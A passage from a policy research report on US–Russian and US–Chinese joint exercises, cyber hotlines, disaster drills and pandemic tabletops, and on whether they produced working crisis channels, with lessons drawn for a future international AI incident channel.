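The arrangements that survived also needed little political support. A joint exercise needs visas, funds and a fresh decision every year by officials who may not want to be seen cooperating with the other side. A message centre has permanent staff in its own capital and stays open unless a government decides to close it. Under the 1987 agreement, a government must give twelve months' notice to withdraw. An AI incident channel with permanent staff on each side would have the same advantage over one that depended on annual meetings.

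New START expired on 5 February 2026, removing one of the largest sources of traffic between the centres. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits informally. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that staff cuts at the State Department and other agencies have reduced the American capacity to carry out a successor treaty.

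In June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that the hotlines with the United States were still working and that the two sides still kept to some strategic agreements, according to Moskva 24's *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают* (2026). Two months later the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of the time, area and direction of long-range missile and space launches, according to Sputnik's *美国及另外40国呼吁对发射弹道导弹进行提前通报* (2026). Russia replied that it did not consider the appeal addressed to it, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The 1988 agreement is a separate commitment, so this reply does not mean that Russia has stopped notifying Washington. The reply suggests that a government may keep an old bilateral routine while refusing to join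 a new one that its rival proposes.

### The cases under the four-question test

None of these cases passes all four questions. The centres have the strongest record of use, but no exercise is known to have led to their creation. Vigilant Eagle has the clearest link between an exercise and what it produced, a set of military procedures, but the two air forces could stop practising them without breaking any published agreement.

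| Case | Did an instrument follow? | Do documents tie it to an exercise? | Would it have come anyway? | Was it used in a later crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Yes, the 1987 agreement | No; the accounts credit senators, experts and officials | Yes, as far as the record shows | Yes, on 11 September 2001 |
| Y2K watch | Yes, the 2000 memorandum on a permanent centre | Partly; Nextgov links the two | Probably; the presidents had announced the plan in 1998 | No; the centre never opened |
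| Missile defence exercises | Only an experimental operating concept | Yes; officers tested it in the exercises | A first version did, before the 2004 exercise | No known use |
| Vigilant Eagle | Handover procedures, with no known treaty or protocol | Yes, in NORAD's own account | Probably not in that form | No known use |
| Avariya-2004 | No; a return visit to Britain followed | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
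| Nuclear terrorism initiative | No known US–Russian instrument; the initiative preceded its exercises | Not applicable | Not applicable | No known use between the two states |

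## Cyber exercises with Beijing, and a cyber hotline with Moscow

In April 2016, American and Chinese officials held a joint exercise on cybercrime and computer intrusions, after years in which their governments had accused each other of hacking. The two governments opened a cyber hotline eight months later. This is weak evidence that the exercise led to the hotline, because the two presidents had promised the hotline before anyone planned the exercise. Washington had also agreed on three cyber links with Moscow in 2013 without any known rehearsal.

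### The 2011 games in Beijing and Washington

The United States and China began with unofficial talks. In 2009, as American complaints about Chinese cyber espionage grew, China proposed a dialogue with prominent Americans outside government. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a RAND study of the two countries' cyber negotiations, traces how the dialogue developed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, headed the American side, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, provided the Chinese side. The two sides first met in Washington in December 2009 and alternated between the two capitals after that. More officials joined over the years, so the talks moved from Track 2 to Track 1.5.

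In 2011 the two institutes added what the press called war games, one in Beijing in June and one in Washington in December. According to the Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012), officials from the State Department and the Pentagon took part alongside Chinese counterparts. James Lewis of CSIS, who arranged the meetings, said officials who came as observers ended up participating. He thought they could speak more freely because think tanks were the hosts.

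In the Beijing game, each side had to say how it would respond to an attack by a sophisticated virus modelled on Stuxnet, which had disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In the Washington game, each side had to say how it would respond to an attack it knew the other had launched.

Adam Segal, a cyber policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who attended several rounds of the dialogue, objects to the term "war games". In the Council's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), he describes scenarios in which the two sides discussed how they would respond to certain cyberattacks and what cooperation they would expect from other states. These were tabletop exercises, and probably simple ones, since neither Lewis nor Segal mentions a control team or injects.

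Lewis said that the first game "went well, the second one not so well". The change of scenario may explain the difference. In the first game, the two sides could discuss a virus of unknown origin as fellow victims, whereas in the second each had to tell the other how it would retaliate. Lewis found the Chinese participants astute and well informed but deeply distrustful of the United States, and he thought those who favoured cooperation were weaker than those who favoured conflict. This is one American organiser's impression, and the State Department and the Pentagon refused to discuss the games.

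The second scenario also skipped the question on which the two sides disagreed most, because it told the players who was responsible for the attack. RAND found that Chinese participants in the dialogue did not trust American claims to have identified an attacker, largely because China was not good at tracing attacks itself. Naming the attacker got the players to discuss retaliation sooner, but it left out the argument over blame that would probably take up the first days of a real crisis. The organisers of an exercise on an AI incident will also have to decide whether to tell the players who was responsible.

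Lewis expected a third game in May 2012. The two institutes met that June, and *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012) reports on the discussions without mentioning a game. Participants worried that the two governments had no channels for communicating in a cyber crisis. Segal said afterwards that China faced significant domestic obstacles to creating them.

The organisers, CSIS and CICIR, later said in a joint statement quoted in Rosenzweig's *US-China Cyber Dialogue* that the agreements reached in their first six meetings had "directly promoted cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries". According to RAND, however, both sides were mostly still putting forward their original positions after nine sessions, the last in February 2015.

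### From the working group to the Obama–Xi agreement

An official cyber working group began in 2013. The Americans wanted China to distinguish between spying for national security, which they expected governments to do to each other, and stealing a company's secrets to help its competitors, which they regarded as illegitimate. Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, doubts that Chinese officials ever embraced the distinction, and notes that some close American allies don't observe it either.

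The working group lasted about a year. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) for breaking into the networks of five companies and a trade union. China immediately withdrew from the group. PBS reported that the group was still on hold in June.

RAND researchers went to Beijing in 2015 and asked officials, military officers and scholars what would bring China back to the talks. Many said that talks could not resume while the indictments stood, and Washington was very unlikely to drop them. But some suggested that the two governments could set up a new dialogue with a different name in a different forum, which China could join without backing down. The arrangement that the presidents announced that September fits this description well. It put the talks under the two countries' law enforcement and security ministries.

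China also had a more urgent reason to return. In April 2015 President Obama had signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that profited from cyber theft. That summer, news reports suggested that he was ready to use it against Chinese state-owned companies and senior officials. Sanctions would have overshadowed President Xi Jinping's first summit in Washington. According to Segal, Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

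At the summit, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. Loretta Lynch, the US attorney general, and Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, were to lead the American side of the new dialogue. According to their *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*, the two countries would also respond promptly to each other's requests for help with investigations, hold regular talks between ministers, and set up a hotline for urgent problems that officials had failed to resolve in other ways.

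Lu (2016), a Chinese scholar, also thought that pressure had driven the agreement. In *America Should Be More Sincere in Collaborating on Network Security*, he wrote that the two countries had until then cooperated mainly in reaction to sudden incidents, such as the indictments and the exposure of an American surveillance programme. He considered this a weakness because it left both sides with little momentum once an incident had passed.

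### The official tabletop exercise of April 2016

The ministers met for the first time in Washington on 1 December 2015, with Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, leading the Chinese side. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015) records a decision to hold a tabletop exercise the following spring. The two sides would agree beforehand on scenarios involving cybercrime, malicious cyber activity and network protection. The stated aim was to help each government better understand the other's "authorities, processes and procedures".

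This aim was modest but practical. Suppose criminals use a server in China to attack an American hospital. American investigators may need someone in China to preserve the server's records before the criminals delete them. They have to know which ministry can order that, what the request must contain and whether anyone will read it at the weekend. A tabletop exercise can show where such a request would get stuck.

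At the same meeting the ministers approved guidelines for these requests, covering what information to include and how quickly to respond. The exercise was still four months away, so it could have tested the guidelines but not produced them. Alongside the exercise, officials also planned to assess a Chinese proposal for a seminar on terrorists' use of technology and consider an American proposal for exchanges between experts on network protection.

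The American delegation in December came from the Justice, Homeland Security and State departments, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies. The Chinese delegation included officials from the ministries of public security, state security, justice, foreign affairs and industry, the party's legal affairs committee and the state internet office. Neither list includes a defence ministry or the armed forces. If similar delegations took part in the exercise, it did not include the officers who would plan or respond to a military cyberattack.

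The ministers also discussed the theft of files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed the personal information of more than 22 million people. American officials privately blamed Beijing. *China, U.S. Agreed on Fighting Cybercrimes* (2015), a China Daily report republished by Beijing Review, said investigations had shown that the theft was a crime and not the work of a state. Treating it as a crime allowed the two governments to discuss it without China admitting anything. Calling an AI incident a malfunction could serve the same purpose, whether or not the other government believed that explanation.

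The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) says that the exercise took place in April and that both sides considered it "informative and effective". No fuller account seems to be public, so it is unclear who played, for how long, or whether any request in the scenario went wrong. The organisers' praise is weak evidence, for the same reason that the favourable questionnaires after many public health exercises are.

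The summary comes from the ministers' dialogue in Beijing on 14 June, which Lynch and Johnson missed because of the mass shooting in Orlando two days earlier. By then the two sides had agreed in a written work plan on the hotline's scope, objective and procedures, and they intended to test the line before September. They also promised to hold a second tabletop exercise before the next dialogue.

Simpler arrangements were taking longer. Reuters' *U.S. sees progress in latest cyber talks with China* (2016) quotes Suzanne Spaulding, a senior homeland security official, saying she was "very pleased to have temporary email addresses" for sharing information. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, noted that getting these addresses had taken half a year. He also cited Chinese press reports that the two countries had worked together to shut down servers controlling botnets (networks of hijacked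 computers).

The email link proved useful. When Segal went to Beijing in January 2017 for another round of the CSIS–CICIR dialogue, Chinese participants told him that the link had handled more than 2,000 incidents, mostly involving botnets, counterfeit websites and flaws in web pages. The figure comes only from the Chinese side, and these incidents were not crises, but it suggests that officials often used a routine technical channel once it existed.

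### The dialogue and the hotline after 2016

The hotline was open by the third dialogue, in December 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) welcomed its launch. It did not mention the second tabletop exercise, and there is no sign that it took place.

President Trump and Xi then reorganised the talks. At their first meeting, in April 2017, they agreed on four new dialogues, including one on law enforcement and cybersecurity. It met on 4 October 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, both sides said that all documents from the earlier rounds remained valid. The Justice Department's four summaries show how the main commitments changed over these two years:

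| Subject | December 2015 | June 2016 | December 2016 | October 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Plan for spring 2016 | Praise for the April exercise; promise of a second | No mention | No mention |
| Hotline | Plan to settle scope, goals and procedures | Agreement on all three; plan for a test | Launch; plan for routine reviews | Promise to keep it and "make full use" of it |
| Investigations | Guidelines for requests and responses | Plan for a workshop on legal assistance | Regular status reports on cases | Promise to respond promptly |
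| Network protection | Expert meeting set for 3 December | Expert seminar set for August | Plan to exchange malware samples and malicious internet addresses | Promise to maintain information sharing |

By October 2017, the agenda covered deportations, narcotics and fugitives as well as cybercrime. The two sides hoped that progress would make another round possible in 2018, but none seems to have taken place. Neither government is known to have used the hotline in a crisis. In 2022 Segal was still recommending a direct dialogue with Beijing on cyber doctrine and operations.

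The talks declined partly because Washington had always wanted them more than Beijing did. A Chinese expert told RAND's researchers in 2015 that cyber issues were among America's five main concerns in the relationship but probably not among China's top ten. Almost everyone the researchers interviewed struggled to name anything specific that China wanted in return for an agreement. Segal adds that China often treated cyber talks as something to offer or withdraw depending on the state of relations.

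The hotline's narrow scope was another weakness. When the presidents announced it, the cybersecurity scholar Herb Lin, quoted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015), noted that it seemed to cover only cybercrime, not national security. He also worried whether anyone would answer, given China's record with a military hotline. CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* confirms that the 2015 deal left out espionage for national security.

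American attempts to discuss military operations made much less progress. In 2014 the Pentagon briefed PLA officials on its doctrine for offensive cyber operations, hoping to show restraint, but the PLA did not reciprocate. A separate expert group on cyber norms, which the presidents set up in 2015, met only once, in May 2016. Segal (2017), in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, found Chinese participants at another CSIS–CICIR meeting still unwilling to talk about military cyber operations. He thought lingering anger over the 2014 indictments was part of the reason.

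So the two governments had rehearsed responding together to criminals, but not to an intrusion by one of their own armed forces, which could do far more damage to relations. An AI incident like the stopped port cranes could easily be neither a crime nor a military intrusion. If a channel covers only crimes or only military attacks, officials will have to determine the cause before they can use it, though they will need it most while the cause is still unknown.

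### Whether Chinese commercial hacking fell

The agreement's main promise was an end to commercial cyber theft, and for a time the agreement seemed to be working. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that network compromises by the Chinese groups it tracked had dropped from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. However, *China, US hold talks to bridge cybersecurity differences* (Shih, 2016) reported the same month that American officials had not conclusively determined whether the agreement had reduced hacking against American companies.

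Only the last eight of FireEye's 39 months came after the agreement, and Segal says that the decline appears to have begun before it. The joint exercise took place a month before the count ended, so it cannot explain the fall. FireEye could also count only intrusions that somebody had detected, and some experts suspected that Chinese hackers had become harder to catch.

Segal gives two explanations for why Chinese hacking fell and later rose again. The first is that China never meant to stop. It was already moving espionage from PLA units to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security, so that the armed forces could focus on preparing for war and the Americans would find fewer intrusions to blame on China. The move would have reduced hacking for a while anyway, and signing the agreement earned Xi diplomatic credit for the reduction and saved his visit. The second is that China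 did hold back for a time but lost its reason to when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment and access to technology.

The timing favours the first explanation for the decline, because the decline began before September 2015. The second may still help to explain why the hacking returned. In November 2017 Segal wrote that security companies had reported a significant decrease in commercial hacking until the previous month. Chinese hackers now seemed to be targeting technologies with both civilian and military uses, which the agreement might not cover, and the American side complained of "backsliding". Segal later concluded that Chinese cyber espionage had clearly returned by 2018, with aerospace, semiconductor and information technology companies among the targets.

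American prosecutors have since alleged that some state hacking never paused, even in the years when the agreement worked best. In July 2021 the United States announced charges against four hackers from China's Ministry of State Security over an alleged espionage campaign from 2011 to 2018.

### Three cyber links with Moscow

In June 2011, the month of the first game in Beijing, American and Russian delegations met in Washington to discuss cyber confidence-building measures. Their joint statement, excerpted by FedScoop, set out plans to exchange information on technical threats, learn more about each other's military views on cyberspace and use existing crisis links for cybersecurity messages around the clock. Howard Schmidt, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, expected all three measures to be in place by the end of the year.

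They took longer than that. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S., Russia Work to Expand Cooperation in Cyberspace* (2011), the White House was still describing the measures as plans in December. Obama and Vladimir Putin finally agreed on them at a summit in June 2013. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) describes three links, each for a different level of urgency:

- The two countries' computer emergency response teams would regularly exchange technical information about malware that appeared to come from the other's territory.
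- Either government could send formal inquiries about serious cyber incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.
- A secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council if an incident became a crisis.

No joint exercise is known to have preceded these links. The White House mentions two years of dialogue and an exchange of policy papers. A joint working group on cyber threats first met in November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. The presidents had agreed on the links five months earlier.

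RAND's researchers suggest that progress with Moscow was faster because the two governments had been negotiating formally with each other for more than fifty years. They also had less to build, since two of the three links ran over existing systems, the risk reduction centres and the leaders' hotline. The Americans and Chinese were still setting up email addresses in 2016. Getting a political commitment was the slow part with Beijing, though, and officials opened the hotline within 15 months of Obama and Xi promising it.

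### The message of 31 October 2016

The United States used the cyber channel in the risk reduction centres to warn Russia on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. It had already concluded that Russia was interfering in the campaign. According to American press reports collected in Voice of America's *Kremlin*, Obama sent the warning in a format designed for crisis communication. NBC Philadelphia quotes part of the text: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." In the same message, the United States said it would hold Russia to those standards.

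The specialist blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016) notes that the message reportedly concerned hacking of the election process, not the earlier theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee. A senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" because it drew no bright line and spelled out no consequences. The official also called the Russian reply non-committal.

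Talking Points Memo's *READ* summarises a later Senate Intelligence Committee report that counted at least eight messages over the cyber hotline, four from each side. Only three had any substance. At one point the Americans supplied technical information about the interference, and the Russian government denied it.

It is hard to say whether the October warning had any effect, because Obama's officials had also been warning Russia by other means. John Brennan, the director of the CIA, raised the interference with the head of Russia's security service in August. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written message from Obama to Putin that threatened severe economic consequences. If Russia did show restraint on election day, any of these warnings might have been responsible, or none of them. The messages did not settle the dispute, and on 29 December the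 White House announced measures against Russia, partly in response to its election hacking.

The choice of channel may have added to the confusion. As the blog post points out, the 2013 link was meant for technical information about intrusions that one side might mistake for an attack, but Obama used it to deter a government he believed was acting deliberately. In December Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the link an ordinary closed line that heads of state use for phone calls, although the Americans had sent a written message. Peskov either had confused two channels or was playing down the warning.

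### The cyber cases under the four-question test

For the April 2016 exercise, the answer to the first question is yes, since a hotline with a written work plan followed it. Only the dates in the documents link the two. In December 2015 the ministers promised to settle the hotline's scope, goals and procedures by their next meeting. Officials held the exercise in April and had agreed on all three points by June. They may well have applied what they learned, because both the exercise and the work plan dealt with how one government's agencies should approach the other's. Comparing a draft of the work plan from before April with the final version would show whether anything changed, but no such draft is known to be public.

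The two governments would almost certainly have set up the hotline without the exercise, because Obama and Xi had committed them to it in September 2015 under the pressure of threatened sanctions. At most, the exercise may have contributed some of the detail in the procedures. On present evidence it fails the fourth question, because the heavy traffic over the email link was routine and nobody has documented a crisis in which the hotline helped.

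The evidence that the 2011 games led to the hotline is weaker. Participants in the same dialogue were discussing the lack of a crisis channel by June 2012, so the games may have helped spread the idea. But the hotline came four years after the games, from a negotiation with a different and better-documented cause.

The Russian links pass the first and last questions, and they show that rivals can agree on a cyber channel without first rehearsing together, at least when they already share a working communications system. The exchange in October 2016 suggests that a rehearsal might have been more useful after the links were set up. American and Russian officials could then have practiced sending a deliberate warning over a line meant for technical inquiries, and learned how the other side would read it.

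## Pandemic and disaster exercises

Storms and diseases seem easier subjects for a joint exercise than hacking, because neither government is attacking the other. American and Chinese soldiers practised disaster relief together almost every year for a decade and a half, but there is very little record of other bilateral exercises in this area. The best-known outbreak exercises with both American and Chinese players were multilateral events run by private organisations, and the same Chinese official took part in the two main ones.

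In October 2019, George Gao, the director-general of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), was a player in an exercise about a coronavirus pandemic. He was also an old friend of his American counterpart. A real coronavirus appeared in Wuhan two months later, testing both the rehearsal and the friendship.

### The Disaster Management Exchange

The US Army's Pacific command and China's PLA held the Disaster Management Exchange about once a year, usually alternating between the two countries. According to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. and China Hold Joint Disaster Management Exercise* (2020), it had three parts: an academic discussion among experts, a tabletop exercise and a field exercise.

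Sources disagree about when the series began. Honolulu Civil Beat's *American Troops Train Remotely With Chinese Army From Schofield* says it started in 2005 as a meeting between senior officers. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser dates the exchanges from 1998. According to US Indo-Pacific Command, the American commander, General Robert Brown, said in 2016 that the series had started 19 years earlier. The armies called the 2017 edition the thirteenth, which fits a 2005 start.

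The exercises grew more practical over time. The National Guard's *U.S., China conduct disaster management exchange* (2013) reports that the PLA joined American soldiers and the US civilian emergency agency at a training area in Hawaii in November 2013. Later editions were held in Oregon in 2017 and Nanjing in 2018. In the 2019 tabletop in Hawaii, officers responded to a volcanic eruption through a multinational coordination centre, where both armies could coordinate their aid to the affected country. Meanwhile, according to DVIDS, soldiers practised search and rescue, medical aid and debris clearance. Exercises in other years simulated a hurricane or an earthquake, according to the U.S. Army's *U.S.-China DME participants hold virtual Expert Academic Exchange*.

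American law partly explains why the two armies practised disaster relief. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser notes that a defence act of 2000 prohibits some direct contact with the Chinese military but makes exceptions for search and rescue and humanitarian assistance. Disaster relief was also politically safe, because nobody is to blame for an earthquake or a volcanic eruption and no government can hide one. The officers therefore never had to decide whether to admit an embarrassing fact to the other side, which is a central difficulty in an outbreak and would be one in an AI incident.

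Evidence of what the exchange achieved comes mostly from the people who ran it. *PLA, US troops find 'common bond' in weeklong disaster response drill* (Zhang, 2018) reports that officers from both countries told China Daily the exchange had improved dialogue between the two militaries. An American sergeant in Nanjing said that many in the group had never dealt with a member of the PLA before. The only known written result is a 2014 arrangement that, according to ClearanceJobs, made the exchange an annual event under an Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) procedure. There is no known real disaster in which the two armies used what they had practised.

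The sixteenth exchange, held online from 10 to 12 November 2020 because of the pandemic, is the last on record. Neither government seems to have announced an end to the series. Beijing cancelled several defence dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, as the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip* explains. By then, nearly two years had passed since the last known exchange, so the series may simply have lapsed.

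### Event 201 and the Munich tabletops

On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, a tabletop exercise that anyone could watch online. Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* describes how 15 leaders from government, business, public health and civil society sat as an imaginary "Pandemic Emergency Board" and gave advice on a contagious and lethal new coronavirus. The organisers' text, reposted as RallyPoint's *The Event 201 scenario*, ends after 18 months with 65 million people dead and the pandemic slowing because the virus has fewer people left to infect.

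The players acted in their real or former jobs, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders*. Gao therefore played the head of China CDC, but he sat on a mixed board rather than on a Chinese team facing an American one. The board's four subjects were vaccines and other medical countermeasures, trade and travel, the economic fallout, and communications. The hosts recommended ways for governments and companies to prevent a pandemic or limit the damage. The four subjects did not include how the country where an outbreak starts should warn the others, though the board may have discussed this under communications.

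The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), co-founded by Sam Nunn, one of the senators behind the risk reduction centres, ran a similar series with the Munich Security Conference. They held the third annual tabletop exercise online in March 2021. *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O’Prey and Isaac, 2021) lists 19 participants, none from a Russian institution. They included Gao; Beth Cameron, a serving senior director at the US National Security Council; and Michael Ryan, head of emergencies at the World Health Organization (WHO).

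In the scenario, an unusual strain of monkeypox breaks out in Brinia, an invented country of 250 million people, during a national holiday. The players learned what was happening from short news videos, which served as injects, and discussed each stage together:

- In June 2022 Brinia has 1,421 cases and four deaths. Gene sequencing shows that the strain resists existing vaccines.
- By January 2023 the virus has reached 83 countries and killed 1.3 million people. Governments that acted early have suffered far fewer deaths than those that played down the danger.
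- In May 2023, with 27 million dead, Brinian intelligence finds that terrorists released the virus. Sympathetic scientists had engineered it at a leading institute in Arnica, a neighbouring country with a history of conflict with Brinia.
- By December 2023 the pandemic has killed 271 million people.

The terrorist plot could have severely tested relations between the rivals, but the organisers used its revelation to start a discussion of laboratory safety instead of having the two countries confront each other. Arnica's government had not ordered the attack, but its weak supervision of laboratories had made the attack possible, and Brinia had good reason to doubt any denial. A government could find itself in Arnica's position if criminals misused an AI agent built by a company in its country.

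They also removed the problem of disclosure by having Brinia promptly report what it knew to the WHO and welcome foreign investigators. Yassif and colleagues acknowledge that this was arguably a "best case". The participants still doubted that anyone would recognise the danger in time. They criticised the WHO's main alarm, the declaration of an international public health emergency, because it can only be on or off. Officials choosing between silence and a full alarm will tend to wait until they are certain. The participants preferred a graded scale like those used for hurricanes.

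The tabletop's influence on later institutions is hard to establish. Yassif and colleagues recommended a graded alert system, a "Joint Assessment Mechanism" to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin, a new body to reduce biological risks from technology, an international preparedness fund and a high-level panel on medical supply chains. They wrote these recommendations after the event, without the participants' help or endorsement. Participants in the 2019 and 2020 tabletops had already discussed the investigation mechanism. By the time the 2021 findings appeared, NTI was working to set up the biosecurity body and campaigning for a fund. A later institution that resembled one of these proposals could therefore have resulted more from NTI's campaigning than from the exercise.

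Both scenarios later caused trouble for their organisers. In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had to explain, in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), that Event 201 had not predicted the outbreak in China. NTI faced similar questions in 2022, when real monkeypox cases appeared in several countries around the date in its scenario. A coincidence like this could be more dangerous after an exercise between rivals, because one government might suspect that the other had known what was coming. Organisers could reduce this risk by having both sides write the scenario together and keep dated copies.

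### The Tianjin guidelines

Contacts between Johns Hopkins and Tianjin University produced a more definite result, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of ten principles for scientists whose research could be misused. In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a model code of conduct drafted by Tianjin scholars to a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. From January 2021 the two universities and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, developed the code into the guidelines. The three organizations kept in close touch with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, and consulted scientists from more than 20 countries.

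The work continued while Washington and Beijing were arguing over the origins of COVID-19. In September 2021 China's ambassador sent the finished text to the UN secretary-general on the government's instructions (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021). A senior Chinese diplomat also presented it at a meeting on the convention in Geneva. Wang's *China proposes global code of conduct for biosecurity amid Covid-19* describes the guidelines as part of China's effort to play a larger role in the field. Beijing probably found the text easier to support because it could present it as a Chinese initiative.

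The guidelines came from ordinary drafting among experts, who started from a text that one of the governments had already sponsored. No joint exercise is known to have contributed. The guidelines are advice to scientists and research institutions, and do not oblige either government to warn the other. The useful precedent for an AI exercise is that non-officials worked on a specific text while both foreign ministries followed the drafting. A Track 2 exercise could follow the same approach and end with a draft notification form for the two governments.

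### Who warned whom about COVID-19

The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) reconstruct the first weeks of the outbreak. The account of what Gao said on the 8 January call comes from Deccan Herald's *25 days that changed the world*, which relies on two people familiar with the American side's version of the call.

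| Date | Who passed on the warning | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission, to the city's hospitals; the notice leaked within 12 minutes | Pneumonia of unknown cause linked to a seafood market |
| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission, to the public | 27 cases |
| 31 December | ProMED, an American-based disease alert service, to its subscribers, including the WHO | A translated Chinese news report about the leaked notices |
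| 3 January 2020 | Chinese officials, to the WHO | A technical briefing |
| 3 January | Gao, to Robert Redfield, director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) | News of the outbreak |
| 5 January | The WHO, to all its member governments | A formal alert |
| 8 January | Gao, to Redfield in private | Spread between people and infections among medical workers |
| 9 January | Chinese state media, to the public | Identification of a new coronavirus |
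| 11 January | A Shanghai laboratory, to the world | The virus's genetic sequence |
| 20 January | Chinese authorities, to the public | Confirmation that people were infecting each other |

Accounts of who first told the WHO were soon confused. On 7 January American diplomats in Beijing reported that Chinese officials had alerted the organisation on 31 December. In fact WHO headquarters had found the ProMED post and asked its China office to follow it up. On 1 January the office formally asked Beijing to verify the outbreak. In its first formal statement, the WHO said only that its office "was informed", without saying by whom. China may thus have reported the outbreak only when asked, although the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting outbreaks, required it to volunteer the news.

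### Where the warnings stopped

A government can fail to warn others because it does not know about the danger, because its officials have not reported it upward, or because it has decided to keep quiet. These cases look the same from abroad. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* makes a related distinction between a state's capacity to detect and report an outbreak internally and its willingness to report one abroad.

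Lack of information explains only part of the delay in Wuhan. By 27 December, a commercial laboratory had told one hospital that it had found a new coronavirus, and a doctor at another hospital had reported three infected members of one family, which suggested contagion. But nobody knew the scale of the outbreak. A later Chinese study found 104 cases and 15 deaths in December, according to Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020). Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, adds that officials and experts focused too much on the market as the source and gave too little weight to the possibility of spread between people.

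Reporting within China failed more clearly. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system through which hospitals could report cases directly to China CDC. In March 2019 Gao said he was very confident that a crisis like SARS would not happen again. Wuhan's hospitals did not enter the new cases into the system in time, and Gao learned of them from online group chats on the evening of 30 December. He called the head of Wuhan's disease-control centre, found that cases were well above the reporting threshold, and alerted the National Health Commission, China's health ministry. The commission sent experts to Wuhan the next day.

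Yang blames the political system around the technology. In practice, local disease-control centres answered to local governments, which wanted stability and control over information. Wuhan reported no new cases while the city and then the province held their annual political meetings. On the day between the two meetings, it cut its case total from 59 to 41. As a result, Beijing did not have the figures to pass on. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* attributes a delay of several weeks in the global response to such local failures.

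But the national authorities also withheld things they knew. On 3 January the National Health Commission told institutions not to publish information about the disease. On 14 January it held a secret video meeting with medical officials across the country. It then sent a 63-page directive whose precautions seemed to assume that the virus was contagious, although the text still said there was "no clear proof" of human transmission. No one in authority publicly confirmed human transmission for another six days. The Shanghai laboratory had to close for "rectification" a day after it released the genetic sequence, though the reason is unclear.

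The US Embassy Beijing's *PRC Response to Pneumonia Cases Shows Increased Transparency Over Past Outbreaks* (2020) praised Chinese officials for releasing general information promptly. But the embassy could not judge the risk because China had not published when patients fell ill or how it defined a case. Some of its contacts also said they had instructions not to discuss the outbreak. A channel for reporting AI incidents could likewise carry prompt messages that omit what the other side most needs to know, such as whether the AI agent involved is still running.

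### What the rehearsals and the friendship changed

China had rehearsed almost exactly this emergency on its own. In July 2019 the National Health Commission ran a national exercise on a novel coronavirus, in which officials practised reporting, testing and transferring patients. Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, prepared for an international military sports event with a similar exercise on MERS, another coronavirus disease. In both scenarios the infection arrived from abroad. This probably made the exercises easier than the real event, because local officials have much less to lose by promptly reporting a foreign traveller's illness than by reporting an outbreak that began in their own city.

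Event 201 did not address this problem either. Taking part gave Gao no authority over Wuhan's hospitals. The exercise may have made him quicker to worry when he saw the messages on 30 December, but his job and the memory of SARS are enough to explain that.

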